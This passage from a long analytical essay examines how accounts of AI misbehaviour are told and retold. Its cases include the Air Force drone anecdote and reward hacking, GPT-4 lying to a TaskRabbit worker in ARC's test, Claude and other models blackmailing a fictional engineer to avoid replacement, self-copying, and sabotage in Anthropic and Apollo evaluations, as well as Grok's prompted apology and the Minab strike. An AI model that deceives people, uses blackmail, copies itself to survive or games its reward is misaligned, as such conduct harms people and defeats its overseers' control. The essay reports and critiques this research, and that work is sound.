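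People who retold Hamilton's story had less to exaggerate than in 2017, because his version already had a machine turning on its operator. They mostly made it sound more authoritative by presenting one officer's anecdote as an official finding. The timing also helped the story, because a few days earlier technology leaders had signed a letter that ranked the danger of AI with that of pandemics and nuclear war.

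The Air Force denied the story on June 2. Its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, said that the service had run no such simulation and that the comments were probably "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal" (C4ISRNET, 2023). Hamilton told the Society that he had misspoken. The Society added a notice to its website describing the scenario as a thought experiment "from outside the military"; Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reproduces the notice. Some people who had spread the story corrected it, including the programmer Simon Willison, who had posted the passage on June 1 and later added an update below it (Willison, 2023).

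Stefanek's appeal to context isn't convincing, since no context would turn "We trained the system" into a hypothetical. A skeptic would also expect the Air Force to deny the story. It was asking for nearly $50 million for Project Venom, which would put autonomous flying software into six F-16 fighters, and a story about an uncontrollable drone was unlikely to help that request. Hamilton's retraction is better evidence, because it embarrassed him. Defense One and C4ISRNET mention no resulting hearing or bill in their coverage.

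### How a scoring rule goes wrong

Hamilton wanted to illustrate a real problem that researchers call *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in a way that its designers did not intend. The Facebook bots' drift away from English was a similar but harmless problem. Training software only compares scores, so whatever the designers leave out of the score has no effect on training.

Suppose that a drone faces ten missile sites and the operator forbids four of the strikes. Hamilton gave no numbers, so these are invented.

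| What the drone does | Rule A: 10 points per site destroyed | Rule B: as A, minus 50 for killing the operator | Rule C: as B, but only approved strikes earn points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| Destroys the tower, then all ten sites | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Under rule A, the drone loses 40 points by obeying. Rule B, the fix in Hamilton's story, makes killing the operator score lower than obeying, but only because the 50-point penalty is larger than those 40 points. If the operator forbade six strikes, the drone would earn 40 points by obeying and 50 by killing the operator, even after the penalty. Rule B also doesn't penalize destroying the tower, because nobody thought to include the tower in the score.

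Neither attack raises the drone's score under rule C, but the rule still isn't safe. The drone now gains 10 points whenever a refusal becomes an approval, so it could gain points by reporting sites as more dangerous than they are. Designers can keep patching rules like this for a long time.

Nothing in the table depends on the drone resenting the operator or wanting anything. Hamilton said the system "started realising" what stood in its way, which suggests a mind working out a plan. In reinforcement learning, the drone would have to happen to try the attack during practice, score well, and so become more likely to repeat it. That could happen only if somebody had built a simulation in which weapons could hit the operator and the drone could fire without approval. Both features would be odd to include, which is another reason to believe that nobody built such a simulation.

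In the same correction, Hamilton said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to know that the outcome was plausible. He was partly right, because a carelessly designed score would reward the attack whether or not anyone tested it. But a thought experiment cannot show how often engineers would choose such a score and also leave a weapon able to fire without permission. Deborah Lee James, a former Air Force secretary, had told Defense News in early 2022 that she doubted the service would let an autonomous system switch targets by itself if people might die as a result.

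Nobody was hurt, so there was no need to assign blame. But readers were still left with a poor idea of who would be responsible if something similar ever happened, because the viral version described only the drone as making choices, when in fact people choose every number in the table.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a *system card*, a developer's account of a model's tests and known problems. One passage described a test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI do what people intend. In the steps reprinted by Boing Boing (2023), GPT-4 messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asks for help with a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asks, half joking, whether it is a robot. The model, "when prompted to reason out loud," reasons that it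 should hide that it is one and make up an excuse, then tells the worker that it has a vision impairment. The passage ends, as Cox quoted it in Vice, "The human then provides the results."

The Alignment Research Center later published the record of its test of GPT-4 in *The TaskRabbit example* and said the exchange had "received more attention than we anticipated." Its researchers wanted to know whether a model could acquire resources and keep itself running without human help. They were looking for abilities slightly beyond what models could then manage, so they helped GPT-4 when it got stuck on something that seemed trivial.

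The prompt told GPT-4 that it could not solve captchas and that it wanted to use 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. Its task was to hire a human to open an account there. GPT-4 posted the job, and a worker opened the account. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another captcha and proposed handing it to another copy of itself. A researcher replaced that idea with new reasoning that the worker knew how to solve captchas.

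The worker solved one captcha, and the site then showed a second. The worker asked about robots only after the second one appeared. GPT-4 wrote its excuse, got the answer, and left a five-star review and a 10 percent tip, but the captcha had expired by then. The researcher did not want to bother the worker again and ended the test, so GPT-4 never logged in.

| Part of the story | Where it came from |
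|---|---|
| The plan to hire a human | ARC's prompt |
| The TaskRabbit account | ARC supplied the login |
| A false name, phone number, email address, and debit card with $250 | ARC supplied them |
| Clicking and typing on the website | A researcher, following GPT-4's commands |
| Going back to the worker for help with the captcha | A researcher's hint |
| The wording of the job and the offer of $20 | GPT-4 |
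| The choice of worker, the review and the tip | GPT-4 |
| Hiding that it was an AI, and the excuse about eyesight | GPT-4 |

The text that ARC published contains no instruction to lie, although it does include a false name, which suggests deception. ARC withheld the opening of the prompt, so outsiders cannot check all of it. ARC had not yet built a tool that let the model use a browser, so a researcher typed the messages, including the lie, and could have declined to send it. Nobody told the worker that the messages came from a model, just as nobody told the Mechanical Turk workers that they were bargaining with Facebook's bots.

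### Harari's version, and Quanta's

The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the story on the talk show *Morning Joe* in fall 2024, on *The Daily Show*, and in a New York Times op-ed. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compared his account with ARC's record. Harari said that OpenAI had given GPT-4 "a test to solve captcha puzzles", and that GPT-4, unable to pass, went to a website where it could hire a human. In his version, the model frighteningly came up with the plan by itself, but the record shows that ARC gave it the plan. Harari also said the worker grew suspicious before helping, but the worker had already opened an account and solved a captcha before becoming suspicious. He concluded that AI can already manipulate people, and one of the hosts called the example "terrifying."

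Much of the leveling happened before Harari heard the story. Quanta Magazine points out that his version nearly matches OpenAI's, because the system card left out the prompts and the human help. ARC's website may not have been much clearer. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, an essay by a self-described layperson, says that a note on the site, visible only on hover, contradicted the text on the page.

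Quanta Magazine describes chatbots as improvisers that carry on from whatever people give them. The internet is full of complaints about captchas from people with poor eyesight, so a model playing a woman who can't solve one will probably mention her eyesight. This explains the choice of excuse well, but the worker was deceived whether GPT-4 was improvising or malicious. GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal what it was, and then wrote a reply that concealed it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute whom the magazine consulted, is skeptical that machines have desires, but she warned that giving such systems access to a bank account could have catastrophic results "even if they're just role-playing."

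Quanta Magazine's debunking also got details wrong. On April 14, 2026, Quanta corrected its account of how people had guided the test. In the corrected version, it still credits OpenAI's researchers with work that ARC did. It also still says GPT-4 forgot what it was doing, though ARC's record shows that GPT-4 proposed a different, useless next step.

The AI Incident Database lists the test as *Incident 498*, alongside cases of real harm. It classes the test as AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals, which is hard to defend when ARC had written the goal into the prompt. The unprompted lie is the strongest part of the case, and a category for deception would have fit it better.

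This history includes no bill, but Harari repeated its lesson to political and business leaders. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he told them that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive" and had already learned to lie. The episode in which a captcha timed out is some evidence that AI agents have learned to lie, but no evidence that they can acquire the will to survive.

### Claude and the fictional engineer

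The claim that Claude has a will to survive comes from a different set of tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and its system card included a scenario in which the model worked as an assistant at an invented company. Testers let the model read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In the system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions, they told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

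Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said that its replacement was more capable and shared its values. It did so more often when the emails implied that the replacement had different values. Earlier models also used blackmail, but less often.

Anthropic added that the model strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The testers therefore designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement.

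In June, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The researchers said they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm," and that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. In an even more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived," most of the models took an action that would have let an executive die.

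A rate from such a test is easy to misread. It is a conditional probability:

P(blackmail) = P(cornered) × P(blackmail | cornered)

A model is "cornered" when its goals are threatened, it has a secret it could use, and it has no acceptable way out. The tests estimate only how often a cornered model resorts to blackmail. The chance that Claude will blackmail its user also depends on how often deployments corner it, so it is wrong to quote 84 percent as that chance. If one deployment in a million cornered a model, a rate of 84 percent would mean about 84 cases of blackmail per hundred million deployments. Dismissing the test because it was staged assumes that deployments never corner a model, but nobody has measured how often they do. Companies raise that frequency when they let agents read more email and act with less supervision.

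Anthropic did not think its findings amounted to a major new risk. It wrote that extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit" in the finished model, which nearly always described openly what it was doing. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested an early version, was more alarmed and advised against releasing that version at all. Anthropic attributed most, but not all, of Apollo's results to the early version's tendency to follow harmful instructions, which the company said later training had largely corrected.

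### From the system card to Congress

The first headlines gave few details of the setup. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) mentions in the body that the emails were fictional. Fortune (2025) also explained the "pretend company," but only after a summary in which the model threatens engineers "who it believed were planning to shut it down." A reader who stopped at the summary would have thought the engineers were real.

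The story reached Congress within five weeks. On June 25, 2025, a House committee held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", mainly about competition with China. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi opened with a clip from *The Matrix*. Representative Neal Dunn asked Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, about the test in which Claude "attempted to blackmail the chief engineer." Clark replied that safety testing might reduce such risks, and Dunn answered, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better." Peter Wildeford, who follows AI policy, described the hearing in an account that thezvi reprints in *Congress Asks Better Questions*.

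Committee members who heard about blackmail and rogue armies could have left the hearing wanting either stricter rules or faster building, since they heard arguments for both. In the official transcript from the U.S. Congress (2025), Representative Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members." He then asked whether it was risky to build data centers abroad, and whether the United States might lose the race by paying too much attention to safety. Clark compared safety features to seat belts, which help to sell cars. Another witness, the defense analyst Thomas Mahnken, said that putting safety first could "absolutely" slow the country down.

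A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers," with results visceral enough to make an abstract risk feel real (reposted in Willison, 2026). That aim is respectable, since policymakers do need examples. But a researcher who wants a vivid result will tend to choose a vivid scenario and remove the dull alternatives that a model would normally take.

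Anthropic's staff sometimes dropped the caveats as well. Daisy McGregor, its UK policy chief, discussed the tests at the Sydney Dialogue, a technology conference, in 2025. According to NDTV, McGregor said yes when asked whether Claude had been ready to kill someone. A clip resurfaced in February 2026, and a post on X presented it as breaking news that Claude was "willing to blackmail and kill". Anthropic had called the tests "extremely contrived", but McGregor's answer spread without that caveat.

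### Does Claude want to survive?

In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told an audience at the Royal Institution in London that a chatbot had copied itself to another server when it learned that its owners would replace it. He concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do." Quanta Magazine matched the story to a test by Apollo Research, which told the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and gave it an email explaining how it might copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in the Claude 4 system card. The card does describe a few cases of self-copying, in scenarios that Anthropic called "stretching the limits of plausibility."

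Hinton's argument does not depend on any of these details. He argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will work out that it must keep existing to achieve whatever goal people gave it, so it will try to survive even if nobody mentions survival. Mitchell replied that people don't behave like this, and that someone fetching a cup of coffee does not start accumulating resources and making sure that nobody can stop them.

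If the model given the Apollo prompt copied itself to promote renewable energy, the goal a human had set for it, it did roughly what Hinton's argument predicts, although the prompt helped a great deal. Quanta Magazine instead treats the prompt as a refutation of Hinton, because a human told the chatbot what to care about. The words "at all cost" make the result much weaker evidence about ordinary requests, for which Mitchell's coffee example is a better guide. Hinton's argument doesn't require models to want to survive the way people do, and none of the tests supports the claim that they do.

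Another objection is that the companies profit from the fear. Quanta Magazine calls these stories "the best advertising money can't buy," since a model that schemes must be powerful. This is probably partly right. But Anthropic also tested its competitors' models and published figures showing that its own did as badly as the worst of them, which companies selling software to businesses don't usually do. The incentive is a good reason to read the setup closely, but it doesn't change what the models wrote.

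### What the developers found when they looked

Anthropic returned to the question in May 2026 with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail: the safety training might have accidentally rewarded bad behavior, the effects of other training might have spilled over, or the safety training might have had a gap. They settled on the third explanation. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no software tools. When a model acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned earlier from huge amounts of text and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and stories about AI tend to have a villain.

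Their experiments support this. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude, perhaps because the different name made the model less likely to act like the character it had learned in safety training. It still misbehaved often under its own name. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the bad behavior. When the researchers added documents about the principles that Anthropic sets for Claude, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

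Anthropic's system card describes something similar to the echo of old news coverage that Batra suspected on Moltbook. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from one of the company's earlier studies, probably because the published transcripts had ended up in its training data.

Reporting on the finding in *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil*, Siddell (2026) blamed "reading too much sci-fi." The AI had threatened an invented colleague, not a human user, and describing a machine corrupted by its reading leaves out the people who chose its training data. The gap in the safety training is the most useful fact for holding the developer to account, but it took a year to come out and makes a much less striking headline.

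The Next Web (2026) gave less weight to the role-play explanation, arguing that an AI playing an evil AI is little different from an evil AI because the harm to the victim is the same. That is true of an agent with real email access. But the test had no real victim, so it cannot show how a model would act toward one.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation, The Next Web reports. That is progress, but Kutasov and colleagues found that the most obvious remedy, training on scenarios that resemble the test, can lower the score without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not. Training on 10,000 examples in which the model resisted a similar temptation cut bad behavior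 only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the model also explained its values cut it to about 3 percent. Conversations in which the model advised users on their own dilemmas worked equally well with a small fraction of the text, and since they look nothing like the test, they give more reason to think that the improvement carries over to other situations. The training data of any model trained since 2025 probably also includes descriptions of the blackmail scenario, which makes that test less informative every year.

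In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from six developers in new simulated scenarios. Some models secretly altered work they objected to, helped users hide fraud, mislabeled data, or coached people to disclose confidential information. The researchers describe these results as early warning signs, not real-world incidents. They also warn against using the rates to rank models, because they deliberately searched for failures and often tailored the details to particular models. Some models remarked that the situation might be a test.

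In July 2026, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* reported on a simulation in which Claude overruled a chief executive and helped an employee blow the whistle. Unlike most earlier reports, it said in its opening summary that the executive was fictional and the scenario deliberately constructed. The summary also raised the question of company incentives, then gave the lead researcher's answer that the results still expose serious gaps in control and accountability. To decide how much weight such a result deserves, Lynch and colleagues suggest asking whether a similar setup could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there.

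## The apology that Grok was reported to have made

Around New Year 2026, news outlets reported that the chatbot Grok was sorry for producing sexualized images of women and children on X, Elon Musk's social network, where it answers people publicly. They also reported that its maker, Musk's AI company xAI, was fixing the problem. Nobody at xAI had told them either thing. Grok wrote the apology because one user asked for it, whereas teams of researchers set up the tests in which GPT-4 deceived a worker and Claude blackmailed an engineer.

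### From the images to the headlines

According to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), Grok's image generation and editing tools reached all users in December 2025. People began replying to women's photographs on X with requests such as "put her in a bikini," and Grok posted the results publicly. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites an estimate that Grok produced up to 6,700 sexualized images an hour over one day in late December. One image, from December 28, showed two young girls.

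A user then asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened." Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) reprints the note. It expressed deep regret, estimated the girls' ages at 12 to 16, blamed "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues." It was signed "Sincerely, Grok."

Reuters had asked xAI for comment and received its stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies." Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, thinks that Reuters reporters mistook Grok's note for a fuller statement from the company, and that other newsrooms adapted the Reuters story. This can't fully explain the coverage, because the Reuters headline collected in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (Molloy, 2026) quotes the phrase "minors in minimal clothing," which isn't in the note. The phrase matches a different reply that Grok gave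 to someone on X, which is also quoted in a Los Angeles Times story carried by ArcaMax. CNBC's "urgently fixing" isn't in the note either. Reporters were apparently treating Grok's replies in general as company statements.

Newsweek's headline described Grok as apologizing. A subheading in The Guardian, "xAI says it is working to improve systems," attributed the chatbot's text to the company. The Hill's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* mentioned that a user had asked for the apology, but only after the headline and opening sentence had presented it as Grok's own. This is another example of leveling, and the detail lost was the user's request, which explained why Grok had produced an apology.

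Ball counts Tech Policy Press, which published the article, among the outlets that got this wrong. Ball suggests that journalists saw what they expected to see, an official-sounding statement from an official-looking account. They also had a precedent from July 2025, when NBC News ran the headline "AI chatbot Grok issues apology for antisemitic posts" after Grok had praised Hitler. Molloy objected to that wording too, in *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, but that time xAI really had posted a statement.

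### What the company did

If xAI was reviewing its safeguards in the first days of January, the review had little visible effect. Techdirt reports that on January 6, Wired counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes of Grok's public output.

On January 9, Grok began showing users a message that only paying subscribers could use the image feature, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026). This message also came from the chatbot, but anyone without a subscription could check it by trying the feature. Virginia's attorney general later argued that the change had merely made the images profitable.

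X announced on January 14 that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and that the limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website. This substantial but partial restriction came about two weeks after the reported promise of a fix.

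### Why the apology was not evidence

A language model writes text piece by piece, and each piece is a likely continuation of what came before. Grok was continuing from the user's request, xAI's standing instructions, and presumably the posts to which the user was replying. The request was worded as if something had gone wrong and Grok should be sorry and explain. Corporate apologies usually express regret, name a failure and promise a review, so a text that imitates one will do the same. The model can write such a text without opening a log, asking an engineer or finding out whether a review exists.

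Grok could still have described the image and its date accurately, since both were publicly visible on X. Ball's verdict that the note's information content was zero is therefore slightly too strong. But it does hold for the two claims that made news, that safeguards had failed and that xAI was reviewing them.

A statement is evidence for a claim only if people would be more likely to see that statement when the claim is true than when it is false. In terms of odds:

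odds after = odds before × P(statement | review) ÷ P(statement | no review)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that xAI is conducting a review. A press officer announces a review 80 percent of the time when there is one and 20 percent of the time when there isn't. The officer's announcement multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the reader's estimate to 80 percent. Now suppose Grok, told to apologize, mentions a review 90 percent of the time whether or not there is one. Grok's mention of a review should leave the reader's estimate at 50 percent. These figures are invented, but the officer's announcement is better evidence because the officer can find out whether there is a review and may get into trouble for lying about it.

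Users on X tested the apology by asking Grok for other versions. One asked for "a defiant non-apology," and Grok wrote that the image was "just pixels" and that xAI was "revolutionizing tech, not babysitting sensitivities." Others had it redo the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from *Star Wars*. The remorseful and defiant notes were both written as statements of xAI's position, but they contradict each other. The defiant one was closer in tone to what Reuters had heard from the company.

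### ChatGPT's admission and Gemini's

In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal sent its subscribers a notification that ChatGPT, "in a stunning moment of self reflection," had admitted to fueling a man's delusions. The man was Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old on the autism spectrum who had become convinced in conversations with ChatGPT that he had discovered a way to travel faster than light. He went to the hospital several times with manic episodes. Molloy points out that the admission came after his mother typed "please self-report what went wrong." Her request, like the one to Grok, presupposed a fault, and the reply was worded as a confession to it.

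The two cases differ in one respect. If Irwin's mother typed her request into the same conversation, ChatGPT had the earlier messages available and may have summarized them fairly. But anybody can read those messages directly, including one assuring Irwin that "Crazy people don't stop to ask, 'Am I crazy?'" The messages don't show how much OpenAI knew, which the Journal's reporter, Julie Jargon, found out by ordinary reporting. Below the chatbot's confession, her article reported that OpenAI had recognized in April, a month before Irwin's worst conversations, that the model was too flattering, and that a former employee said AI companies had not made fixing the problem a priority.

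Lawyers have used such confessions too. In a copyright suit against Google early in 2026, the publishers Hachette and Cengage stated that its chatbot Gemini had "confirmed" that its training material included a particular novel. A model has no list of the texts it was trained on, so Ball argues that Gemini cannot confirm this. The publishers' lawyers also say that Gemini reproduced long passages of copyrighted books word for word. If it did, that is much better evidence, because a model would be very unlikely to do so without having processed the text. Ball suspects that the lawyers may have included the confession partly to get Google to explain in court how its training works.

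Similarly, the images were good evidence of what Grok would do on request, but the apology showed only that it would also write apologies.

### What newsrooms changed

Reuters amended both its headline and its story, though the original wording remained in the web address. Most of the other articles were still online with unchanged headlines when Techdirt wrote about them on January 7. Ball, writing two months later, mentions no outlet that had changed its rules because of the episode.

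The Associated Press had already told its journalists in 2023 to treat generative AI output as unvetted source material. Under that rule, a reporter could have quoted Grok's note as a curiosity but would have needed a person at xAI to confirm that there was a review.

Molloy recommends naming the company in the headline and, when it refuses to answer, leading with the refusal. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Ball that she searches her drafts for "AI" to make sure she hasn't used it as a noun. Such careful wording is useful, but it wouldn't have been enough here. The sentence "Text generated by Grok states that xAI is reviewing its safeguards" avoids anthropomorphism but still repeats a claim that nobody had checked.

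### Whether the headlines protected xAI

Molloy calls such headlines "a gift to tech companies" and argues that the chatbot is blamed while Musk and his executives face no scrutiny. The effect of wording on readers has to be tested in experiments, but officials' actions are on record.

Authorities acted almost at once. The Paris prosecutor's office confirmed on January 2 that it would investigate the images (Hendrix, 2026, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*). It added the new allegations to an existing case over X's algorithm. By January 3, Malaysia's communications regulator was investigating both X and some of its users, and a Brazilian lawmaker had reported Grok and X to federal prosecutors (Fortune, 2026). Malaysia and Indonesia then temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on January 12 (Ofcom, 2026, *Investigation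 into X Internet Unlimited Company*), and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act on January 26 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*).

| Authority | Legal basis | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutor's office | French criminal law, including offenses of spreading sexual deepfakes and complicity in possessing sexual images of minors | Judicial investigation since May 6; prosecutors want judges to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation |
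| Ofcom (United Kingdom) | Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content | Open, with no provisional finding by October 14 |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35, which require X to assess and mitigate systemic risks | Open, with no outcome by December 3 |
| Attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon | State consumer protection laws | Lawsuits filed November 23; Virginia seeks $2,500 per willful violation |

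All of these cases target companies or the people who ran them. Even the French charge of denying crimes against humanity, which prosecutors describe as "facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok," is part of a case against Musk, Yaccarino and the companies. The strong form of Molloy's claim is therefore wrong.

The cases have produced few consequences so far, and other factors explain this better than the headlines do. Euronews (2026) reported that Musk and Yaccarino did not attend voluntary interviews in Paris in April, and the US Justice Department reportedly refused to help the French, according to Washington Examiner's *French authorities elevate Musk and X investigation to criminal inquiry*. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that British law did not let Ofcom investigate the standalone Grok service for generating the images, so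 Ofcom's case concerns X. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that the US administration has been pressing Europe to enforce the Act less. She also found that X had filed three annual risk reports under the Act without mentioning Grok. A new EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026, though Vergnolle doubts that more rules will help if regulators don't enforce the old ones.

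A weaker version of Molloy's claim is more plausible. For several days, the headlines gave readers reason to think that xAI had admitted a mistake and was correcting it, which may have reduced the pressure on the company to say anything, though there is no way to test this.

The word "lapses" may also have helped xAI, because it implies that adequate safeguards existed and had briefly failed. Virginia disputes this in its lawsuit, arguing that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature." The state cites Grok's published instructions, which told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words like "teenage" did not necessarily mean underage. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. A court may reject Virginia's argument, but these claims concern people's decisions, which a generated apology was unlikely to mention.

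When the company spoke for itself, it blamed its users, not its chatbot. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, its first case of this kind. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI was also facing suits that argued the company was responsible. In November, under its new name of SpaceX Super Intelligence, it told Virginia and Oregon that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool and that it had promptly tightened its protections. People who request such images certainly deserve blame, but they did not decide how easily Grok would produce them.

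## The school strike in Minab and the question of what chose the target

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attack killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Within days, people were asking whether an AI system, perhaps Anthropic's Claude, had picked the school as a target. The records that would settle the question are secret, unlike the request that produced Grok's apology, which anyone on X could look up. The Pentagon had released no findings by November 26, so the cause remains unresolved.

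### Who said that AI chose the school

According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), critics were so quick to blame AI partly because reports had already described how the US military used Claude in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and because Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. On March 6, Futurism reported that the Pentagon would not say whether it had used AI to target the school, according to AI Productivity's *Pentagon Won't Confirm If AI Was Used to Target Iranian School*. The situation met Allport and Postman's two conditions for rumor, since the deaths mattered a great deal and official information was missing.

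The most prominent early version of the claim was a question from House Democrats. On March 12, more than 120 of them asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, "including the use of the Maven Smart System," to identify the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. Maven is the military's main targeting software.

Others stated AI's role as fact. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) states that Maven's "algorithmic recommendations contributed to a mistaken attack." That summary is labeled "AI generated." Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* went further and stated that Maven had generated the target, using an AI layer built on Claude. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* was more careful, using both "purportedly" and "reportedly"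 in its title.

A more reasoned case came from msukhareva, who writes the newsletter *AI Realist* and offered it as a personal opinion. The argument was that US forces hit too many targets in the opening hours for people to have found and checked them all without AI, so an AI system may well have misclassified the school from old data. The scale of the attack is good evidence that the military used AI somewhere in the campaign, but weak evidence that AI misclassified the school, because armed forces compile lists of fixed targets years in advance and can strike many of them in one day.

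Baker (2026) complained in *Kill Chain* that the coverage was about the wrong system. Reporters asked whether Claude had selected the school, and The New Yorker asked whether it might resort to blackmail to preserve itself, while "nobody was arguing about Maven." The claim about Maven is too strong, since the House letter had named it nine days earlier. But the blackmail question supports Baker's complaint, because it came from Anthropic's tests with the fictional engineer and had nothing to do with how the military keeps its target lists.

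The story became more pointed again in September, after officials described an unreleased Pentagon review to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists outdated intelligence and "a gutted civilian-protection office" alongside the AI system. The headline mentions only AI, and the Pentagon had not publicly blamed anything.

### How a building becomes a target

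Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the Maven Smart System under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system identified which unit was best placed to hit a target and proposed how to attack it and with what munitions. Albergotti adds that it can suggest targets and help staff rank them, and that it cuts planning from hours or days to minutes.

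The base next to the school was a fixed site, and the military normally selects such targets well ahead of a war. Albergotti's account and the one in The New York Times (2026) together give roughly these steps:

1. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency and elsewhere record what a site is. US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, keeps a target list that the military has built up over decades, and military lawyers review it.
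2. If a record is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer satellite images from another agency.
3. Officers at Central Command create the coordinates for a strike. Maven can help them rank the target and match it with a weapon.
4. In the last day or two before the strike, reviewers look at the target again. If something seems odd, they can have image-analysis software compare old and new pictures of the site.
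5. A commander authorizes the strike.

Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and cannot correct errors in the military's official databases, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. But EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the school site. Both statements could be true. If analysts had put the building on the target list years ago, Maven could have recommended it by ranking it highly. If Maven proposed a building that nobody had listed, "the AI chose it" would be much closer to the truth. The public reporting doesn't settle which happened, though most of it points to an old entry.

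Accounts of Claude's part differ too. The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti said it scans and summarizes documents. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) gives it a larger role, as one of the tools Maven uses to generate and rank targets. All three concern the system in general, and none shows that Claude processed anything about the school. The Pentagon had also used another language model, Grok, in Project Maven for operations against Iran, according to a government court brief reported in Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

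### Old records, ignored warnings and reliance on software

The best-supported explanation is that the military's information was out of date. The New York Times reported on March 11 that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labeled the building as a military target. The school had once been part of the base but was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed three public entrances, a sports field, and walls painted blue and pink.

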